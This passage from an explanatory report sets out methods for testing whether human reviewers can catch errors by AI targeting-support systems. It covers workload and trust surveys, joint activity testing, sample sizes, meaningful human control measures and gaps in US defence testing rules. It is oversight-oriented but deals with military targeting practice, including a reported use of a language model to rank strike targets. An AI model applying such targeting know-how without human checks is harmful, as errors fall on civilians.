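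In the NASA Task Load Index, the best-known workload survey, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The ratings can show that one display is more tiring than another at the same catch rate. But a reviewer who has stopped checking will truthfully report an easy shift. A single rating at the end of a shift can also hide ten frantic minutes among seven calm hours, so testers should collect a rating after each condition.

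To measure trust, the Institute for Defense Analyses developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), a nine-question survey of how well people think they understand a system and how well they think it performs. Porter and Fealing (2022) explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that researchers previously had to infer trust from how much people relied on a system. A survey lets testers study trust and reliance separately, as in the West Point comparison. TOAST is most informative when testers repeat it. If the machine's error rate triples in haze and the crew's trust doesn't change, the crew either hasn't noticed or doesn't know how haze affects the machine.

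The survey's questions about understanding record only what people believe they understand. To check this, testers can show reviewers 20 new cases and ask what the machine will do with each. If each question has a yes-or-no answer, someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The choice of cases matters more than the number. A reviewer who always predicts that the machine will be correct would score 95% on ordinary cases from the invented cell, so about half of the 20 should be cases that the machine gets wrong. Even a perfect score in a quiet room doesn't show that the reviewer will remember the machine's weaknesses when 40 nominations are waiting.

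Behavior logs record which files people opened and for how long, what was on the screen, when they first asked for more evidence, and when they rejected or recalled something. They are the best protection against honest mistakes in self-reports. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, in which software developers with AI tools took 19% longer on their tasks but believed they had been 20% faster.

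Logs also have gaps. An image may stay open for 40 seconds without anyone looking at it, and doubts that reviewers voice to each other are lost unless someone records the room. After the session, testers can replay a few decisions and ask the reviewer what she was thinking, preferably before she learns which ones were wrong. People still invent neat reasons for what they did, so testers should use her account to explain the log, not to override it.

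### Testing the team as the machine gets worse

Catch rates under six conditions don't show how quickly the team's performance declines as the machine's advice gets worse. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found little research or guidance on evaluating such teams at the limits of the AI's abilities. An Ohio State laboratory has been developing *joint activity testing* since 2020 to try to supply a method. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as measuring the performance of people and machine together as the challenge to them increases. The aim is to use the rate at which performance changes to anticipate how the team would do in cases that nobody tested.

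Its largest published trial, from June 2025, involved 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each rated their concern for ten patients from past intensive-care records. The researchers chose some cases on which the AI did well, some on which it did moderately and some on which it did badly. Participants worked without AI, with its percentage prediction of an emergency, with its notes on the relevant data, or with both. Ratings were good if they were high for patients who turned out to be emergencies and low for the others.

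Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. These percentages are relative to the difference between participants' ratings of emergencies and of other patients when they worked alone. A loss of around 100% therefore means that the AI moved their ratings in the wrong direction by about that whole difference.

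The notes barely changed this. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants could see data that contradicted a wrong prediction, but the prediction appeared as a solid red bar that overwhelmed the other information. Nurses working without the algorithm found some of the cases it got wrong easy. Their strengths seemed complementary, so testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested a strong team.

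The study had many participants for this kind of research (the laboratory's earlier tests had mostly used 20 to 30), but only ten patient cases. Only a few of those cases can fall at the misleading end, and some peculiarity of those few could account for much of the loss. Most participants were also undergraduates, and no patient depended on their answers. The direction of the result is convincing because it fits the experiments on explanations and automation bias, but the 120% figure shouldn't be used in a forecast for a targeting cell.

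In the review cell, testers could pick 30 objects: ten that the machine classifies well, ten on which it is doubtful and ten that it gets confidently wrong. Half of the crews would judge each object with the machine's label and half without, so that nobody saw the same object twice. Now suppose the testers compare two displays:

| Machine's performance | Share of real cases | Correct decisions, display A | Correct decisions, display B |
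|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 96% | 92% |
| Doubtful | 8% | 85% | 84% |
| Confidently wrong | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| Weighted average | | 93.6% | 90.7% |

Reviewers perform better on average with display A, but their performance drops sharply when the machine is confidently wrong. A commander might accept A for counting trucks but insist on display B for buildings in towns. The machine is wrong in a third of the session's cases, so the session can't measure how often reviewers would notice an error on an ordinary night. The test with realistic error rates is still needed alongside it.

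Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that the method is slower and more expensive than automatic tests of an algorithm, and needs considerable expertise. When they forecast beyond the tested cases, they also assume that performance will keep changing at the same rate as difficulty increases, but a team's performance may decline gradually over three levels of difficulty and then collapse at the fourth.

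### How many trials

Suppose a commander requires that the cell miss fewer than 5% of wrong nominations, and wants 95% confidence in the result. If the crews miss none at all, the number of trials, *n*, has to satisfy

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The left side is the chance that a cell with a true miss rate of 5% would catch all *n* errors by luck. At 58 trials it is 5.1% and at 59 it is 4.8%, so the test needs 59 seeded errors and no misses. If the crews miss one, it needs 93. (The cell as specified would have no hope, since even a full check misses 20%.)

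This assumes that the trials are independent, which they aren't if one crew supplies many of them. A careful crew will tend to catch most of its errors, and a tired or badly trained one will miss several. Statisticians describe this resemblance with the *within-crew correlation*, ρ, which is 0 if results from the same crew are no more alike than results from different crews, and 1 if they are identical. For *m* trials per crew, testers multiply the number of trials by the *design effect*:

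design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten trials per crew and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The test then needs about 166 trials (59 × 2.8, rounded up), which requires 17 crews.

| Trials per crew | Design effect | Trials needed | Crews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 59 | 59 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 107 | 22 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 166 | 17 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 284 | 15 |
| 50 | 10.8 | 638 | 13 |

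Running more than about ten trials per crew barely reduces the number of crews the test needs, and at this correlation that number never falls below 12. A program that borrows two crews for a month will collect many trials but learn little about the other crews in the service.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. If nobody misses anything, testers can't estimate from the results how much crews differ, so they have to take the figure from an earlier trial or choose a cautious one. Errors can also resemble one another, so fifty outdated barracks records from the same database may amount to one test of whether reviewers distrust that database.

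A test that allows no misses also often fails good teams. A cell with a true miss rate of 2% easily meets the requirement, but it has only a 30% chance of catching all 59 errors in 59 trials. Using 181 independent trials and allowing up to four misses would give the same protection against passing a bad cell, and the good cell would pass about 70% of the time. With ten trials per crew, the design effect raises the number of trials needed from 181 to 507, which requires 51 crews.

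All of these figures are for one condition. Eighteen crews, which divide evenly among six orders, would supply 1,080 trials across the matrix and spend about 330 hours in the simulator. Few programs will pay for that, but a program can run the full number of trials for the one or two conditions that worry the commander most and fewer for the rest, as long as it reports how little the smaller samples can establish. If crews catch all 20 of 20 independent errors, for example, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 14%.

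### What simulation can replace

Live trials are expensive, so testers will want to do most of the work in simulation. Pentagon testers distinguish *live* tests, which use real people and equipment, from *virtual* tests, in which real people operate simulated systems, and *constructive* tests, in which the people are simulated too. A review cell suits virtual testing unusually well because its reviewers already work at screens. Kim and Hutto (2025), of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, argue for building human-AI teaming into simulations that mix all three.

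Constructive simulations can cover thousands of queue lengths and link failures overnight, but they can't add to the 59 trials because the programmer sets the simulated reviewer's catch rate. Even a million runs would only reproduce that assumed rate more precisely.

Virtual tests show how real people behave, but in an artificial setting. The Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems treats simulation as a complement to live testing and tells testers to compare the two statistically, in spread as well as average, since a simulator could match the crew's average recall time but miss the slowest cases. The companion guidebook on AI-enabled systems, however, says that current simulations are not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions, and that a simulation approved for conventional systems will probably need fresh validation. Terrain that looks right to a pilot, for example,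 may lack the textures that a classifier uses to find a truck.

Validation also takes many trials. If crews catch 80% of 50 seeded errors in the simulator and 80% of another 50 in a field exercise, the true catch rates could still plausibly differ by 16 percentage points in either direction, even if the trials were independent.

Testers can reproduce the fatigue of war by running a session in the tenth hour of a night shift or on the fifth night in a row, though the units that lend the crews rarely like this. It would be unethical, however, to make participants fear for their lives. The guidebook on autonomous systems acknowledges that its methods for human-machine teams assume people respond predictably, which may not be true under stress.

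The largest omission from a simulated test may be real consequences. A reviewer in a simulator knows that no one is in the building. She may pass it more casually than she would a real one, or check it more carefully because observers are watching. In a war she may also have lost friends that week, or know that the launcher she is hesitating over could fire on troops nearby. It isn't clear whether these pressures would raise or lower her catch rate, so testers can't apply a standard correction to the simulator's result. They can compare her test logs with logs from real operations, which show times and opened files even if the right answers aren't available. If she opened the newest image for 90% of buildings in the test and 40% in the field, the test result no longer describes how she reviews buildings in the field.

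### Deciding what the results allow

The decision should consider each row of the matrix separately, since a single pass or fail would discard most of the results. Suppose the crews meet the standard in every condition except old data. The commander could restrict the system to targets with recently verified records, or the engineers could make the machine hold targets with old records. Holds add work for the crew, so the testers would then have to repeat at least the old-data and overload conditions.

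Repeat tests would also need new seeded errors. Once engineers know which outdated building records the crews missed, they can correct those records without fixing whatever let them go out of date. Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that such patches can introduce new weaknesses. They prefer evaluations that help people recognize and recover from failures no test anticipated.

Repeating a test makes it more likely that a cell will pass by luck. A cell with a true miss rate of 5% has a 4.8% chance of catching 59 errors in a row, but if the program may run the test five times without improving anything, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 22%. The report to the commander should therefore list every attempt, including the failures, with the software version and the crews that took part.

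## Measuring whether people remain in control

A crew can spot an error and still fail to control the outcome. If a reviewer cancels the strike on the former barracks but the ship receives the cancellation after launch, her log shows good judgment even though the missile hits the building. Besides checking the reviewer's decisions, testers therefore need to find out whether the final action follows from what responsible people wanted, and whether any of those people understood what the machine would do.

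### Responding to reasons and tracing to a person

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for control. They write about autonomous weapons, but the conditions also suit a staff using decision support because both conditions apply to people and machines as one system. They argue that having a person in the loop isn't enough, since that person's job might consist of pushing a button when a light comes on.

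Their first condition is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that someone knows a thing only if they would not have believed it had it been false. One of their examples is a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on its photographs but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

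To observe tracking, testers can prepare several versions of one case. In the first, a building is a barracks. In the second, it has become a clinic, and nothing else has changed. If the team strikes the building in both versions or spares it in both, the outcome doesn't depend on how the building is used, which is the fact that matters. A third version can change something irrelevant, such as adding snow to the roof, and the outcome should stay the same.

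The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person who helps design or use the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them answerable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without any bad intentions. If the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine, nobody meets both requirements.

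Testers can check the tracing condition by picking ten outcomes from an exercise log and asking the unit who would answer for each. They then ask the people named what the machine does when a record is nine years old or when two databases disagree. If those people refer every such question to the manufacturer, none of them meets the condition, even though the unit has named them as the people to blame.

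Neither condition guarantees a good outcome. A commander who deliberately uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have it fully under control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, so a control test can't replace a legal review.

### Four properties to check

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for, and illustrates them with automated cars and hiring software. The checks in the right-hand column apply these properties to the invented review cell.

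| Property | What testers could observe |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally acceptable use and stays inside it | They insert 20 objects, ten of them in places that the commander has ruled out, such as hospital grounds, and see whether the machine withholds all ten |
| People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | They pause the work and compare who the reviewer thinks is checking a record's age with what the software is doing |
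| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires | They ask the person responsible for stopping a strike to stop one, with the usual tools and in the usual time |
| Actions of the machine link to people who knew that they were responsible | They trace ten passed nominations back to every human decision behind them, including the setting of the classifier's threshold |

The second property can fail without anyone noticing. A driver may believe that the car is in control while its software treats the driver as in control. In the cell, the reviewer may assume that the software has rejected outdated records, while its designers assumed that reviewers would do so.

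For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who signs off on a hiring program's list without examining the candidates has the authority to reject it but little ability to judge it. A reviewer with 20 seconds per target is in much the same position.

The fourth property has to hold both backward and forward in time. An investigator should be able to trace an outcome to the decisions that led to it, and an engineer who lowers a threshold should know at the time that more trucks will end up on a target list.

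Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that determining whether a system stays within its moral limits is "not a binary check". Some of these observations have a yes or no answer, such as whether the machine withheld all ten objects, but someone still has to judge whether the commander ruled out the right places.

### Control in simulated missions

TNO, a Dutch research organization that works for the defense ministry, has tried to study control with soldiers. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, propose three things to measure in the laboratory:

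- *Experienced control* is how far people feel in control, according to questionnaires and interviews.
- *Moral ability* is whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to make the right decision and understand its moral side.
- *Values evaluation* is whether the team's behavior matched the people's own values, for example by asking them afterwards whether its decisions were ethically appropriate.

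The team invited eight soldiers to try a mission in virtual reality. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a town where an explosion had wrecked a block of flats. Unarmed, dog-shaped robots helped them search for victims and gather intelligence about possible attackers. The soldiers said that not knowing what a robot was doing out of sight weakened their sense of control. Several thought control was important but did not want to have to approve many of the robot's actions to get it.

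These comments were useful for design, and the researchers added requirements to show the robot's location and limit communication load. But the exercise was an early look at how working in such a team might feel, and it didn't establish how often the soldiers could have stopped a robot that was about to do something wrong. People can feel in control when they have little control, like a reviewer who glances at every nomination and never learns which ones were wrong. Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a decision is also risky, because they may defend what they did. Testers can reduce this problem by recording what people want before anyone sees the machine's answer.

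What testers should measure also depends on when people exercise control. *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, a December 2025 report from NATO's Science and Technology Organization, distinguishes control in real time from control in advance, one controller from several, and direct from indirect control. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes what each kind demands of people. Someone who steers a drone directly needs to know what is happening now. If several people share control, each may know only part of the situation, as long as the group knows all of it. Someone who gives precise instructions hours ahead has to imagine what the machine may encounter. If they give it only a goal, they also need to predict how it will pursue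 that goal.

A test that pauses the action and asks people about the current situation therefore suits the reviewers but not the commander who wrote the order the night before. Testers could ask the commander to list what might go wrong during the mission, and later compare the list with what went wrong.

Methods for measuring human control are still developing. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* describes a laboratory test that can measure the degree of human control. However, NATO STO called for more work on robust evaluation metrics after a symposium on information warfare.

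### A number for the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a single measure of how much people contribute to a system's actions. If Y is the machine's information and Z is the final action, then

human share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

H stands for *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. An outsider with no information would have H(Z) bits of uncertainty about the final action, and H(Z|Y) bits after seeing what the machine produced. The ratio H(Z|Y)/H(Z) is the share of the uncertainty that the machine's information leaves open, which in this model only the people can settle. The score ranges from 0, when the machine's information completely determines the action, to 1, when the action is independent of it.

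Suppose a machine recommends "strike" half the time and "hold" half the time, and the person follows either recommendation in 95% of cases. The final action is then also "strike" half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. After seeing the recommendation, the outsider can predict the action with 95% certainty, which leaves

H(Z|Y) = −0.95 × log₂(0.95) − 0.05 × log₂(0.05) = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The human share is therefore about 0.29. But the same score can describe very different people. Suppose that 5% of the machine's recommendations are wrong, equally often in both directions:

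| What the person does | Human share | Wrong recommendations corrected | Final actions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses every wrong recommendation and no others | 0.29 | 100% | 100% |
| Rolls a 20-sided die and reverses the recommendation on a 1 | 0.29 | 5% | 90.5% |
| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 100% | 5% |

The first two people get the same score because each departs from the machine's recommendation 5% of the time, and the formula doesn't include whether they were right to do so. The coin-tosser gets the highest possible score. The person who always does the opposite gets 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the action perfectly. Testers have to report the measure alongside a catch rate and a false rejection rate, from which they can also calculate d'.

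The score also depends on which of the machine's decisions testers count. If they look only at the 60 nominations that reach the review cell each hour, and treat the nomination as Y, the score is 1. The machine recommended all 60, so its recommendation can't explain why reviewers passed some and rejected others. If testers include the 540 objects that the machine screened out, the score falls to 0.13 for six reviewers doing full checks, and to 0.04 for reviewers who only glance and reject 2% of correct nominations. The wider count is fairer because the machine did most of the selection before reviewers saw anything.

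Douer and Meyer reach a similar conclusion from a model of an autonomous weapon. The human's causal share in the outcome is often low even when people perform major functions, so they consider broad policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading. They separate this causal share from the duties of a person's role, because an operator can be fully answerable for an outcome that the machine almost entirely determined. Designers can use a low causal share to identify that mismatch.

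A unit could calculate the measure every week from ordinary logs, without knowing the right answers. If the cell's score fell from 0.13 to 0.04, a supervisor would know that something had changed, but the unit would need a test with known answers to find out whether the machine had improved or the reviewers had stopped checking its output.

The model also has limits that matter in war. It assumes that conditions are stable and that the person knows the machine's general abilities, and it does not account for time. Douer and Meyer advise caution with the calculated values when these assumptions fail. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a later demonstration of the model, presents its analysis as a proof of concept.

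### The wrong-machine test

The tracking condition suggests a more direct test: when the machine is wrong, does the outcome change to what informed people would have ordered, in time? The test could proceed as follows:

1. Before any crew takes part, the people who would normally answer for a strike study each case with all the evidence and no time limit. They write down what they would order.
2. Testers fix the deadline, which is the last moment at which anyone can still change the outcome.
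3. Crews work through cases in which the machine is wrong. They also work through matching cases in which it is right.
4. Testers count a catch only if the final outcome matches the written order by the deadline.

If the people in the first step disagree about a case, testers should leave it out of the score and report the disagreement to the commander. The disagreement may mean that the rules are unclear, and changing the display will not fix that.

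Suppose testers use this to measure the review cell's ability to recall nominations. In each invented case, the cell has already passed a wrong nomination to the planners, and evidence of the mistake becomes available before the launch. The testers run 60 cases under normal conditions, 60 with old data that make the evidence less clear, and 60 with the usual link to the planners down.

| Condition | Cases | Crew decides to recall | Strike stopped in time | Share stopped | 95% interval |
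|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 50 | 48 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| Old data | 60 | 31 | 30 | 50% | 38% to 62% |
| Lost link | 60 | 48 | 18 | 30% | 20% to 43% |
| All together | 180 | 129 | 96 | 53% | 46% to 60% |

The pooled figure of 53% understates control in normal conditions and greatly overstates it when the link is lost. It also depends on how many cases of each kind the testers ran. If they had run 300 normal cases with the same 80% success, the pooled figure would be 69%, even though the crews had performed no better. Weighting the conditions by how often they occur in service would help, but an enemy can change how often they occur, and has a reason to jam the link if jamming cuts the share of wrong strikes that the cell stops from 80% to 30%.

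The intervals assume independent cases. If six crews had each supplied ten cases per condition, with the within-crew correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, the intervals would widen to about 59% to 92% for normal conditions and about 15% to 51% for a lost link, which is still clearly lower.

A test that counted only the crews' decisions to recall would not detect the problem with the lost link. Crews with a lost link decided to recall 48 wrong nominations, compared with 50 under normal conditions, but 30 of their recalls arrived too late. With old data, nearly all the failures occurred because crews saw no reason to recall. Better training might help with the old data, but it could address at most 12 of the 42 failures with a lost link. Preventing the other 30 would require a second way to reach the planners.

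### Turning results into limits

Whether 80% is enough depends on how many mistakes people will tolerate. For the recall step, the threshold follows from

required share stopped = 1 − (wrong strikes tolerated ÷ wrong nominations passed)

Six reviewers doing full checks pass 0.6 wrong nominations an hour. If planners strike everything they receive and the commander tolerates 0.3 wrong strikes an hour, the recall step has to stop at least half of these nominations. The tolerated rate amounts to more than two wrong strikes in an eight-hour shift. A commander who sees the limit as a number of strikes per shift, rather than as a percentage, may choose a much stricter one, especially for buildings in towns.

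The recall step must also stop a larger share of wrong nominations when the machine performs worse. In haze, the same six reviewers would pass 1.8 wrong nominations an hour, so the recall step would have to stop 83% of them to keep wrong strikes at 0.3 an hour. Even the result for normal conditions is below 83%.

Suppose the commander accepts the 50% threshold for vehicles in open country and requires the whole interval to lie above it. The cell passes under normal conditions. The result with old data is inconclusive, so the machine should hold any nomination whose record is past the age limit until someone checks it. The cell fails when the link is lost, so the planners should suspend launches against its targets until the link returns.

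Under the suspension, a strike must wait unless the planners know that a recall could reach them. The planners' own equipment must detect a lost link, because the cell can't report the loss over that same link. The suspension will also delay correct strikes, and some target vehicles will drive away in the meantime. Once it is in place, testers would have to repeat the lost-link cases, since the suspension might fail or the planners might ignore it.

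Theory doesn't set a threshold for human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may need to set a "reasonable threshold" for how reliably a system responds to the facts. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* asks what threshold makes control "meaningful" and who exercises that control.

The commander who will answer for the strikes is the natural person to set the threshold, with advice from lawyers and before seeing any results. Neither the company that sells the system nor the office whose program depends on a pass should set it. Testers can work out what each threshold would mean in wrong strikes and lost targets, but technical analysis can't settle how to trade one against the other. Civilians near the targets are most at risk but have no say in the decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest including representatives of civilians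 when designers analyze moral risks, and the same people could comment on thresholds. A higher command should also set a minimum that a local commander can raise but not lower, or the threshold may slip during a busy week.

### Conditions nobody tested

The simplest rule is to treat an untested condition as a failed one. If no crew has worked with the system in snow, the machine withholds its nominations when it snows, or people do the work without it. A commander may have good reason to override this rule, for example when troops are under fire. The commander should then state which condition is untested, and the override should be recorded and expire after a short time.

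This rule works only for conditions that someone can recognize. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass give the example of a drone that has to photograph a village from low altitude. Its operator plans a route that avoids sacred buildings, but the drone meets a funeral procession. The moral decision that the operator made in advance was good for the village the operator imagined, but no sensor identifies a funeral and nobody had written an instruction for one.

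The sooner an authorization expires, the less likely an unforeseen situation is to arise while it is in force. If one arises every 20 hours on average, the chance is about 10% for a two-hour authorization and about 70% for a 24-hour one. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite the Israeli Harpy, a munition that searches for a radar with a particular signature and attacks it without further instructions. In their example it can search for at most two hours, so its user has to predict only that far ahead. They add that its designers didn't intend it for unpredictable places such as cities.

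Staffs can also favor actions they can undo. Under conditions that haven't been tested, the machine might still redirect a camera or flag something for an analyst, but not send a nomination to the planners. Each surprise should be included in the next round of tests.

### Control through command

Many officers would object to this way of looking for control, because commanders explain what they want, set limits and trust subordinates to act rather than approving each step. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this practice, known as mission command, to machines. It argues that human control in the usual sense assumes little autonomy and a lot of micromanagement, depends on communication links that an enemy will attack, and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. Devitt (2023) introduced the term "meaningful human command" for a related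 idea, in which people authorize a machine's future actions through directives written beforehand.

The objection is largely right about where control lies. By the time a reviewer sees a nomination, others have chosen the area, the types of target, the databases and the pace. According to the preliminary findings on Minab, the failure began with a years-old record, and another approval step on the day would probably not have exposed it.

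Control through command needs testing as much as control through approval. Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional robotic vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify him with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message wasn't delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

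Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and the detour does seem sensible. But the order didn't specify what to do if the notification failed, so the response depended on the vehicle's software, and approval came after the detour had begun. Testers can use the wrong-machine test to examine such an order before anyone relies on it, keeping the order fixed and changing the circumstances. In one version, the detour makes the route 40% longer. In another, it leads through a crowded village, and in a third, the soldier's condition suddenly gets worse. The commander writes down beforehand what he would want the vehicle to do in each case, and the testers compare this with what it does. If the two differ, either the order or the software needs work.

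The same method applies to planning staffs. Testers could plant an outdated entry for a building in a target list weeks before an exercise, then see whether anyone removes it before the simulated launch and, if so, at which desk.

Hepworth and colleagues also argue that a chain of human responsibility always exists, because people decide to deploy the system. The people in that chain can always be named, but the tracing condition requires more than that. An earlier version of the objection held that NATO's targeting procedures, if commanders follow them, are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that requiring commanders to understand a system does not make them able to. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who says a general would have to weigh, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular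 place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. Testers can put those questions to real commanders and check the answers against the system's test results.

Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this. They write that mission command depends on mutual trust that doesn't carry over to machines, and the vehicle in their story has been trained, evaluated and certified for such missions. They therefore disagree with the advocates of control less than the change of word suggests. Both sides need evidence that a machine will do what its commander would have wanted in situations the commander didn't describe.

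### When the numbers become a formality

When a score is required, people may aim only to pass. Crews may learn to recognize seeded errors, program offices may choose easy cases, and a slide may still show "control: 80%" years after the software has changed. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that designing for human control "cannot be captured in a simple checklist". According to Nordic Defence Sector, a NATO research group also rejects treating human control as a simple attribute and describes it as part of a complex system of people and technology.

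This danger is real, but giving up numbers wouldn't remove it. Armed forces already use the 100% of strikes that people approve as a measure of control, and it is an unusually poor one because it can't fall. A catch rate under jamming can at least reveal poor performance.

Testers can make the tests harder to game by having an outside team write the cases and by reporting a short account of the worst failures alongside the scores. A commander will probably learn more from reading how one crew lost 20 minutes trying to reach the planners than from the interval around 30%. Each score should also have a consequence that people agreed on beforehand, such as suspending launches when the link is down, because a test is only a formality if no result could restrict the system's use.

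### When intervention does harm

People can also worsen decisions by intervening. The six careful reviewers lower the cell's share of correct decisions, and the crew of the *Vincennes* overrode correct information about a civilian airliner. Requiring more human control could cause more such cases, and the soldiers in TNO's simulation had reason to resist approving everything.

The wrong-machine test includes cases in which the machine is right, so it doesn't reward intervention for its own sake. Suppose one crew stops 90% of wrong nominations and 40% of right ones, and another stops 80% and 5%. In an hour with 3 wrong nominations and 57 right ones, the first crew stops 0.3 more wrong ones but also about 20 more right ones. Its extra interventions are worthwhile only if a wrong strike is more than about 66 times as bad as a lost target. That may be true of a wrong strike on a school, but it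 probably isn't true of one on a truck in the desert. The human share has no such safeguard, and nobody should set a target for it, because a crew could raise it by disagreeing at random.

In some tasks, the test may show that no crew can improve the outcome in the time available. People should then exercise control earlier, by deciding where and when the machine may act alone. The naval gun system Goalkeeper, for example, can fire autonomously at incoming missiles, but according to van Diggelen and colleagues, crews use that mode only against fast missiles in open waters, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Testers would have to check whether crews switch the mode off as the ship approaches a port, and how long that takes.

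## What official rules require before and after fielding

A program office has little reason to measure how fast a ship's crew can switch off an automatic gun unless a rule or contract requires it. In the United States, the most specific rule is the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers *operational tests* of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These tests use representative users, missions and opposition, and are done in addition to the developmental tests that engineers run while building a system.

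### The manual on operational testing

Each program's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team. Testers then have to assess, among other things:

- how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it should perform as expected
- whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react to it, so as to prevent unintended outcomes
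- how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, and how often it does things nobody asked of it

In the invented review cell, testers could meet the first requirement by asking reviewers to predict what the machine will nominate in haze and in sunshine. To meet the second, they might load a faulty map that shifts every building by 200 meters, then watch which reviewers notice and what they do.

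The manual also requires a set of test data that developers never see, which must include unfamiliar examples and may include faulty inputs. This makes it harder for a company to tune its classifier to the test data.

These requirements amount to a real test, but each program decides how hard it is. The manual sets no passing score, number of crews or share of wrong outputs that people must catch. It measures "workload" by how much work the system can handle, not how stretched the reviewers are. A program could arguably comply by showing that 12 reviewers predict the machine's behavior fairly well, without measuring how many wrong nominations they let through.

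A larger gap is that the manual does not apply to generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, or to reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding results. It concentrates on software that learns from labeled examples, and the Pentagon promised to extend it once test procedures for the other kinds had matured. The published version still carries its original date, December 9, 2024, and the exclusion. (Oddly, test plans must still allow for "hallucinations", a typical fault of the software that the manual leaves out.)

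The model that draws yellow boxes on drone video is therefore covered, but a language model that summarizes reports about the same site is not. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and rank targets in the Iran campaign. The Pentagon's general rules on operational testing presumably still apply to such software, but testers have no procedure written for it.

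Two later measures could fill the gap. Congress's defense act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defense and intelligence officials until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. White House officials review those methods before any publication, and some may stay classified.

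### The weapons directive and decision support

Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, realistic testing and, for most autonomous weapons, reviews by senior officials before development and again before fielding. It does not always require a person in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon, and the weapon then selects the individual targets.

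The Pentagon has described its rule as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed official says the department ensures a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official cites the directive for the view that an operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. That may be true of current practice, but the directive allows commanders to field weapons that select targets without an operator if they have the required approvals.

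The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover software that only nominates targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how a revised directive would prevent friendly fire, and his letter, Gallego (2026), covers targeting recommendations as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

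A wider definition could take in weather software and fuel calculators, which also contribute to strikes, and senior officials can't review them all. A workable definition might cover only software that nominates targets, ranks them or removes them from view. Without a change like this, a language model that nominates a building as a target falls outside both the manual, because it is generative, and the directive, because it isn't a weapon. The laws of war still bind the people who act on its advice, but neither document requires anyone to test whether those people can catch its mistakes.

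### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new public version seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest version outsiders can compare with what programs do.

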